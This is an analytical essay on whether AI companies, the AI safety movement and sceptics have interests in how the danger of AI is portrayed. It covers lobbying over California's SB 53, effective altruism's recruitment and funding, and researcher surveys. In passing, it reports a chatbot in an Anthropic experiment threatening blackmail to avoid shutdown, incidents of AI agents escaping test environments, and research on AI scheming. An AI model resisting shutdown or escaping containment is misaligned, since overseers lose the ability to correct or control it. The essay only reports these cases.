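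Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies benefit enormously from warning about their own products. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he compares them with American cigarette companies, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies have found a new method, which is to point to an enormous future harm. This makes today's problems look small and implies that only the makers of AI can control it. He notes that even the nuclear industry never tried this.

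Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events in 2023 as evidence. In March, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on training more powerful models, but none of the executives who signed the call kept to it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

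The sequence is weaker evidence than it seems. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the March letter, so they broke no promise by continuing to train models. Musk signed it and announced his own AI company that July, which invites suspicion. But von der Leyen could have had many reasons to weaken the Act, and Kayser-Bril does not show that fear of extinction was one of them. He thinks it is unlikely that executives held a secret meeting, and suggests that they simply noticed how well the extinction story worked.

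*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that AI companies benefit from warnings about extinction and finds a gap at each step. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the surge of investment and the surge of worry, rather than the worry causing the investment. Even if talk of extinction did bring in money, that would not show that people paid less attention to bias as a result. OpenAI's restrictive agreements with its staff also discouraged them from discussing harm of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company wants people to talk about extinction.

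Experiments can test at least one of the steps. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 in the United States in the first, 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain in the second, and 4,800 in the United States in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

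The extinction headlines frightened people a little, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harm by 0.18, though these ratings should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from present harm. The third experiment found a smaller rise, too weak to be sure of. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harm than a catastrophe.

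In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines thought that present harm would matter less if it occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that three or four would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual threshold. After correction for the number of tests, the result fell just short of significance. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes drew a modest conclusion in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

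The experiments measured opinions straight after people had read five headlines, while the public has heard these warnings for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, since rating one highly left no less for the others, whereas a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to choose which dangers to examine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the result as evidence against the claim that the warnings distract individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

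The public record is mixed on whether warnings of extinction drew institutions' attention away from other harms of AI. When Britain held the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth with democracy, rights and fairness. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that same week, covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years. Nobody knows what the foundation would have given without the statement, but it clearly remained interested in bias.

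### The capture accusation

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known accusation of capture in a 7,000-word essay in June 2023. He believed that AI would not kill anyone, and he used Yandle's theory to explain why people feared it. In his account, the Baptists truly believed in the danger, while the bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He wanted governments to stop big companies from building such a cartel on "incorrect claims of AI risk" (quoted in The Decoder, *Will AI save the world?*). Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he had his own interest in this argument.

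Yandle later applied the theory to AI in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that could license powerful AI systems and withdraw those licences. Microsoft's president then compared such licences to driving licences, and Google also called for regulation. Yandle thought that Altman might be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. His appeal "may well be altruistic", but a company that helps to write the standards gains an advantage over those that must meet them later. Fortune reported in June 2023 that Altman said he too opposed regulatory capture, even though he had recommended licences for systems above a certain level of capability.

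The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but argues that regulatory capture can happen anyway. Legislators know little about AI and depend on the companies for technical advice. The companies also have a strong reason to seek protection because competition is severe, and the price of a given quality of AI has fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023.

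Matt Stoller, a writer who campaigns against monopolies, connected the theory to the share sales of 2026. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) charges that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic was preparing to go public. Stoller doubts that the leading companies make a profit and thinks that cheap Chinese models threaten them, which would give them a strong motive. However, part of the panic he describes began when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and it seems unlikely that either company arranged that.

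*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. The researchers approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that barriers to entry were a goal. One said the idea made no sense for an industry in which a single training run might cost a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps small companies out.

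Some experts described milder versions of capture. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want a law that copied what they already did, because it would cost them nothing and force competitors to catch up. Most interviewees did not think anyone had captured American AI policy so far. The researchers interviewed only 17 people, some of whom they found through personal referrals, so the sample cannot represent the whole field.

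### What the companies asked legislators for

If AI companies warn of catastrophe to get strict rules, they would be expected to lobby for those rules in private, or at least accept them when a legislature proposes them.

In Europe, AI companies mostly lobbied for weaker rules. Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had written that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The paper shows OpenAI trying to avoid a regulatory burden that a would-be cartel might have welcomed, though someone could sincerely believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that its successors might not be. Wei and colleagues also heard of attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold for its stricter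 duties. They concluded that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 offered a better opportunity for regulatory capture. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they failed to do so. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to its author, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic first asked for amendments to limit penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and not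 smaller ones that might be dangerous.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and its main duties fall on developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that an early version of New York's RAISE Act might harm smaller companies, but the bill's sponsor insisted that it covered only the largest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version.

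These thresholds seriously weaken the accusation, because SB 53 imposes its main costs on large companies and leaves most small ones alone. The law could still burden a large rival whose safety procedures are worse than Anthropic's, since Anthropic already published much of what it requires. That would fit the former staffer's theory. But the law does little to stop start-ups, which were Andreessen's concern, or cheap Chinese models, which were Stoller's.

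Critics looking for a policy that benefits Anthropic at its rivals' expense have a better case in restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China than in SB 53. The restrictions would clearly hamper some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Amodei has argued for them publicly since at least January 2025, on grounds of national security. He may be right about security, and he has worried about an arms race since before Anthropic existed.

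Altman's views on licensing have also changed in a direction the theory does not predict. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". OpenAI was by then far larger than in 2023 and better able to afford a licence. That spring it also asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws, while Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on such laws. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation able to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. OpenAI's president had meanwhile helped fund a political campaign group that supports lighter regulation.

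Congress may soon provide a harder test of Andreessen's theory. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares the three major proposals that members had put forward by then. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is close to the licence Altman requested in 2023. If large companies ask for such a requirement with conditions that only they can meet, the theory will look much stronger. If they try to remove it, the theory will look weaker, and critics will have reason to ask how seriously the companies take their own warnings.

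News reports of lobbying from 2023 to 2025 support the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of 27 methods by which companies influence or escape regulation. The most common justification for this, found in 16 per cent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape (15 per cent) and then national interest and competitiveness. The danger of extinction was not among the 11 recurring justifications. On this evidence, companies that want to weaken a law argue that it will make the country poorer or slower than China. This also counts against Kayser-Bril's explanation of what happened to the AI Act.

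The study may have missed some uses of fear, however, because its list of methods includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them. Three quarters of the articles came from a single news agency, Reuters. The articles were also hard to classify. Before discussion, the two people who read each one had chosen identical methods for only 21 of the 100.

### Anthropic in late 2026

Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting either too much regulation or too little. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, charged that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei asks for too little. He expected very powerful AI within one or two years, yet wanted laws to begin with transparency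 and add binding rules later. Almost three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the adoption of SB 53, so that plan would probably be too slow if his forecast is right.

A company would be unlikely to propose rules that look too weak for the danger it describes if it wanted to use fear to capture its regulator. It might propose them to seem responsible while giving up little, but a sincere executive might also propose them if he or she doubted that Congress would pass anything stronger.

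On 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its share offering, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that month, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, that the organisers complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also pointed out that in February it had dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The signatories plainly disagreed about the danger, but they shared the view that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words.

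The dropped promise is the best evidence for that view. Anthropic's warnings did not soften as its financial stake grew, but it weakened its commitment to act on them unilaterally. Its executives may sincerely believe that pausing alone would only give the lead to less careful companies. But that is also the most profitable belief for them to hold, and their statements from before 2021 do not establish that they held it then.

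Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Smaller-scale research would continue. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

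That figure measures what the world gains from the delay rather than what Anthropic loses. If rivals keep working, a company could lose many customers by waiting and still hardly slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Anthropic's loss matters more as evidence of sincerity, but it is hard to estimate. The company can keep selling its existing models, and its new investors might take the delay as a sign of good management, or even of how powerful the next model will be. A delay that raised the share price would not be a costly signal. The delay would be much harder to explain as advertising if Anthropic extended it past January while a competitor released a stronger model and took its customers.

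## What do AI safety organisations and their members gain or lose?

The charities and research groups that warn about AI don't sell models, but they need donors, and their staff have salaries, reputations and friendships that would suffer if people came to believe the danger was imaginary. Together with their funders, these groups form the AI safety movement, which tries to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Much of it grew out of *effective altruism*, a movement that began around 2011 and tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

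Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) charge that alarming claims by famous entrepreneurs and philosophers win attention, political power and venture capital. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on *existential risk* from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects) and found many bold claims with little support. This criticism of the papers' arguments is fair, but examining a paper's assumptions cannot show why anyone wrote it. Evidence about motive has to come from what people in the AI safety movement tell each other and what they give up.

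### Malaria nets and superintelligence

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, watched effective altruists online for four years without joining in. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) analyses 4,836 of the more than 12,000 documents she had collected, including forum posts, tax filings and old versions of web pages. She did not interview members because the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's leading organisations, advised them to seek its coaching before giving interviews. She expected them to be more candid on their own forums.

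Gleiberman argues that the effective altruism movement had two messages. Its popular books and articles asked people to give to charities that trials had shown to be effective, such as those that hand out malaria nets, but its most committed members cared more about AI and other threats to humanity's future. Both groups could use the word "impartiality", which meant to newcomers that a child in Africa matters as much as a child next door, and to committed members that people who will live in a million years matter as much as people alive now.

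The Centre described its recruitment with a *funnel model* borrowed from marketing. At the top is an audience that has only heard of effective altruism. Some of these people become followers, and some followers become participants, who often pledge a tenth of their income. Contributors go to conferences or run local groups, and the few who reach the core plan their careers around the movement's ideas. People can stop or leave at any stage, but the Centre aimed to bring as many as possible to the bottom, where AI mattered most. According to Gleiberman, the movement introduced people to its ideas through global poverty because hardly anyone objects to it as a cause.

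Her evidence includes some blunt statements. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, the group that runs the pledge, told a student that an affiliated careers service should "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let committed members hear about existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the oldest research group in AI safety, wrote in 2015 that putting AI in the movement's public image would be "shooting yourself in the foot". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and already agreed with the core about AI, was still uneasy about the arrangement, which he described as "somewhat resembling a conspiracy or a church".

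Other members rejected the charge of bait and switch. One wrote in 2022 that accepting the arguments about AI had taken several years, but added, "I never felt duped". The leaders had not kept the route secret. William MacAskill, a co-founder, wrote in 2012 that new members tended to start with an interest in poverty or animal suffering and that arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. The careers group 80,000 Hours has put AI at the top of its public list of problems since 2016. Gleiberman herself says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", and she found all those forum posts on the open internet.

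This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy but a weaker one to the advice of 2011, since a newcomer who trusts a brochure has no reason to search a forum for a different story. By 2019 one guide advised organisers to mention the stranger causes early so that nobody would feel tricked, which suggests that some people had. Gleiberman collected quotations and did not survey members, so her study cannot show how many.

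The leaders she quotes seem to have sincerely believed something strange and wanted converts. Someone who wanted to profit from fear of AI would have advertised that fear, but these leaders kept fairly quiet about AI because they thought it would put off recruits and donors. They also admitted to one another that they were more worried than they sounded. The coin-jar advisers who stood to gain did the reverse.

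### How a community learns what to worry about

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the movement produces its knowledge. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with common values and methods of finding things out, and look at four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The community has informed major decisions in her life and career, and she realises that it also has a growing influence on how the technology industry, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI.

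None of these activities requires insincerity, but the people who estimate how large the danger is are often the same people who believe it deserves a career. A forecaster who concluded that the danger was tiny would also be implying that her friends had chosen the wrong jobs. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this mixture of moral conviction and factual claims to judge the claims. The mixture does not show that the claims are wrong, since researchers in other fields, such as those who study earthquakes, also tend to believe that what they study is important.

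Whether a community corrects its mistakes depends partly on who can take part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many safety researchers publish on their own forums because journals and conferences are too slow for them. The more selective of these, the AI Alignment Forum, requires new members to have "significant trust" from existing ones, and its moderators say that working as an alignment researcher is not enough. This may keep out ill-informed contributors, but it may also make it harder for well-informed sceptics to be heard.

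### Who pays, and for what

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the foundation had given more than $205 million since January 2024, or about $100 million a year, to groups working on the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, received cryptocurrency worth about $660 million from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021, Politico reported in 2024.

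The money pays for research, training and jobs. One training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Its applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Donors have also paid for people to work in government. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity with funding from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. This arrangement gives congressional offices with small budgets free expert help and lets the funder choose which experts are available to them.

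Whether a job in AI safety is a sacrifice depends on the alternative. An engineer who turns down OpenAI for a charity probably gives up a lot of money. A doctoral student may give up none, because the average stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and the safety charities have more to spend than most university departments. Comforts could also make the move easier, and Gleiberman adds that some donations pay for them. Members have argued that personal assistants and similar support make important people more productive. She also used British land records to confirm that a leading organisation had bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, for about £15 million.

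The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* points out that two of the movement's main funders, Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Campaign groups backed by the AI industry accuse the movement of promoting regulation that favours Anthropic. It is unclear which way the investments should bias a donor, because a general halt to AI development, which some of the movement's groups demand, would presumably cost an investor in Anthropic a great deal.

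### Paying for an audience

Until recently, the movement spent most of its money on persuading experts and officials. In 2025 and 2026, several groups began to pay people who make online videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. That amounts to $1.2 million a year, just over one per cent of what Coefficient Giving spends on AI annually. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced in 2025 that it would use emotional video advertisements and "strategic influencer collaborations".

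Campaign groups can pay to reach a much larger audience. ControlAI, a British group, got about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but a single paid collaboration brought 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of the popular programme SciShow reached 1.8 million. SciShow's best-known presenter, Hank Green, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took other views seriously. So the sponsorship did not require him to share ControlAI's belief, and it does not seem to have changed his mind.

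Other creators may be more open to influence. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced video makers in the spring of 2026. It required 60 per cent of their output in that period to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, so they received the money before they had a settled opinion on the subject.

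Creators can gain views by exaggerating, whatever they believe. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, told the fellows about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he found a detail in Anthropic's report that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. On the other side of the debate, marketing agencies acting for a group linked to the AI industry have also offered $5,000 for a TikTok about the threat from Chinese AI, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

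### Did the money come before the belief?

The founders' fears came well before the large grants. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. Its first aim was to speed up the creation of an AI more capable than humans. It changed direction in 2005, after its staff concluded that such a machine might kill everyone. The institute depended on gifts from a few private donors, most of whom had presumably been attracted by the original aim, so the new belief was unlikely to please them.

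The history of the largest funder also suggests that belief in AI risk led to funding. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and advised against donating to it. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a priority. Karnofsky has since written that his views have "a wacky, sci-fi feel" and are far from where he expected to end up. He was giving out money rather than seeking it, so nobody was in a position to pay him for changing his mind.

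Once a funder has formed a view, however, it can shape a field by choosing whom to pay, as Holman and Bruner argued that companies do. Suppose 100 young researchers want to study AI and 20 of them fear a catastrophe. If a foundation pays 15 of these 20 to work on safety full time, and the other 80 take ordinary software jobs, almost everyone who studies the danger professionally will be afraid of it. Campos and Schiff mention the criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture". This kind of selection could explain that, but so could the community having learned most of its ideas from the same few writers.

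The sudden loss of one large funder offers a rough test of what happens when the movement's stake changes. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up a fund that committed large sums to the movement. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community remained strong afterwards. If its members had warned about AI only for Bankman-Fried's money, many should have stopped. But the movement still had a stake, because Open Philanthropy was still making grants and ChatGPT's release that same month soon drew new attention to AI.

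The motives of people now entering the field are harder to judge than those of the founders. Some of those competing for places in training programmes have worried about AI for years, and others probably began to worry when AI safety became a respectable career. Some applicants want both to help prevent a catastrophe and to have an interesting job, and there may be no fact about which motive came first.

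### Two resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote detailed public forecasts about AI before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so the job did not create his interest in the subject. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI then asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, and told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

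OpenAI withdrew the threat after Vox reported on it in May 2024, but Kokotajlo could not have known this would happen when he refused, so his refusal is still as strong a signal. $1.7 million would have been a high price for somebody who only wanted to be famous for criticising OpenAI, especially as the fame was not guaranteed. He did become well known later. He set up the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* had a very large readership in 2025, and journalists now regularly ask for his opinion.

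Jacob Coxon's case is more ambiguous. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to reporters the next day. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that sceptics still saw such warnings as marketing.

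According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". However, he still owned shares in OpenAI. If frightening statements impress investors, as critics of the companies believe, they might raise the value of those shares too, though they might also lead to regulation that lowered it.

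A person who wanted both the money and the attention would have had a strong reason to wait two months. The sacrifice is therefore decent evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote. However, Axios does not give the value of the shares, and a young researcher with his experience can expect well-paid work. He might also have lost the audience by waiting. He told Wired that his post had spread because it came shortly after several incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments.

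Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon, but within a day he had a Wikipedia article. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) called him the face of AI safety. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and that he was considering work as an independent commentator or at an auditing agency. It added that he almost certainly had more choices than a week earlier. Some people suspected that somebody had organised the reaction. Obsolete answered that if money could buy more than 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. Even if Coxon had professional help with publicity, that would explain the size of his audience but wouldn't explain his beliefs.

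His statements fit poorly with the idea that he would say anything for attention. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was worried about what competition would make it do later. A scandal would have made a better story. He also wrote, in a passage reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their staff believe.

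Some of those staff agreed with him openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

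This agreement confirms Coxon's report of what people in the industry believe. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because Hubinger and Christiano belong to the same small community and had read the same arguments for years. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill answered Coxon in a piece about a "contagion of fear", which Willison (2026) recommended on his blog. Fear can spread among colleagues, but colleagues can also reach the same conclusion independently from the same evidence, and people inside one community find it hard to tell which has happened.

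### Do other AI researchers agree?

The best evidence from outside the movement comes from surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has run these surveys since 2016. It conducted the latest in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle summarises the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, shows more precisely what such answers can establish.

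One of the survey's questions asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

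The answers changed with the wording. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that extinction or disempowerment would result specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. That can't be right if the chance from AI advances of every kind is 5 per cent, because the 5 per cent would already include loss of control. The respondents probably had no exact figure in mind and gave one that seemed to suit the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to similar effects in forecasts of when AI will match humans, and warns that surveys may attract researchers who expect the most from their field.

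About 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace's group contacted in 2023 took part. Suppose 40 per cent of the respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. That is 6 of every 100 researchers contacted. If the 85 who did not answer were just as likely to be this worried, the share in the whole field is 40 per cent. If they were half as likely, it is 23 per cent, and if none of them was this worried, it is 6 per cent. The last assumption is extreme, but nobody can rule out the second from the answers alone.

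Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying how AI would kill anyone. Grace replied that it was worth finding out whether most researchers took the danger seriously. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, she argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Critics have a reason to check her group's questions, which are public, because the group has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

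Researchers sound much less worried when surveys ask open questions. A survey from University College London let researchers describe their own concerns, and only 3 per cent worried about an apocalypse, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). But someone who thinks a danger has a 5 per cent chance of happening may still not mention it, just as few drivers asked about their worries would bring up a fatal crash. The same blog cites a finding that only 21 per cent of surveyed experts had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The people who know the arguments best are the most worried, perhaps because the arguments are good, or perhaps because people who find them unconvincing stop reading about them.

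People in the AI safety movement give much higher estimates of the risk than other researchers. Before a meeting for the movement's leaders in February 2026, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent. The question differs from Grace's and was asked more than two years later, but a fivefold gap still needs explaining. The movement may attract people who are already worried, membership may make people more worried, or specialists may understand the danger better.

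Most of the surveyed researchers earn their living by improving AI and have little to gain from telling the public that it might kill everyone. Many of them still think the danger deserves serious attention, so that view can be explained without appealing to interested motives. Interest and selection more plausibly explain the extra confidence inside the movement. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, though some of them may have reasons other than the risk of extinction.

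### Friends, status and dissent

In 2020 an effective altruist wrote on the movement's forum about being undecided on the importance of the distant future and still drawn to malaria nets. "Basically all the smart EA people I trust" seemed to accept that the distant future was important, and this created "a vague obligation to join in too". Kuran and Sunstein would recognise both of the writer's motives. It is sensible to learn from clever people one trusts, and uncomfortable to disagree with them.

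The social pressure may be unusually strong in AI safety because its members see so much of each other. Transformer describes researchers in London and around San Francisco who work, live and go out with people from the same circle, including staff at AI companies and at the foundations that fund safety research. It also quotes Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, who compared studies of scheming by AI systems with 1970s research that claimed to have taught language to apes. They argue that in both fields, a close group of committed researchers tended to read too much into striking anecdotes. They still take the danger of scheming seriously and want better experiments.

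Douglas and Wildavsky argue that volunteer groups need a vast external danger to hold them together. Their theory fits the early forums better than the present movement, which can keep people with salaries and grants. That money may also give members more to lose by dissenting. A former employee of one of the movement's organisations criticised its recruitment in 2017 under the name "Anonymous", perhaps because speaking openly seemed risky.

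Others spoke openly without obvious harm. Kulveit put his own name to the comparison with a conspiracy or a church, and a summer school he leads received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in the following years. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a competition for essays that might change its mind about AI, with $225,000 in prizes. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI soon. The other went to Quintin Pope for an essay attacking one of the main arguments for expecting a sudden catastrophe.

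These are good signs, since a group that wanted only to protect its beliefs would not pay people to attack them. But Kulveit disagreed about how to present the danger, not whether it existed, and a prize for outsiders does not give a sceptic a career in the field. Someone who decides that AI is harmless will usually leave AI safety for another job. Counting the dissenters who remain therefore understates the disagreement among everyone who has passed through the movement.

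Belonging to the AI safety movement can make people less outspoken as well as more. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic, and whose partner already does, would find it more awkward to call for the company to be shut down than to warn about extinction.

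## Who gains from calling the danger of AI exaggerated?

People who call the danger of AI exaggerated can also gain from being believed, like the manufacturer of Ruth's stove. The evidence from drug trials applies most directly to them, since it mostly concerns reassurance from people who stand to benefit from it. But many sceptics own no part of the AI industry, and some reached their view before the industry had much money to offer.

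### What stricter rules would cost

Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz make most of their profit from a few young companies that grow enormously, so they would lose from any rule that slowed the whole industry, even one that treated every company alike. A rule that favoured large companies over small ones would affect Andreessen Horowitz less predictably, because it has bought shares in both OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer whose models anyone can download.

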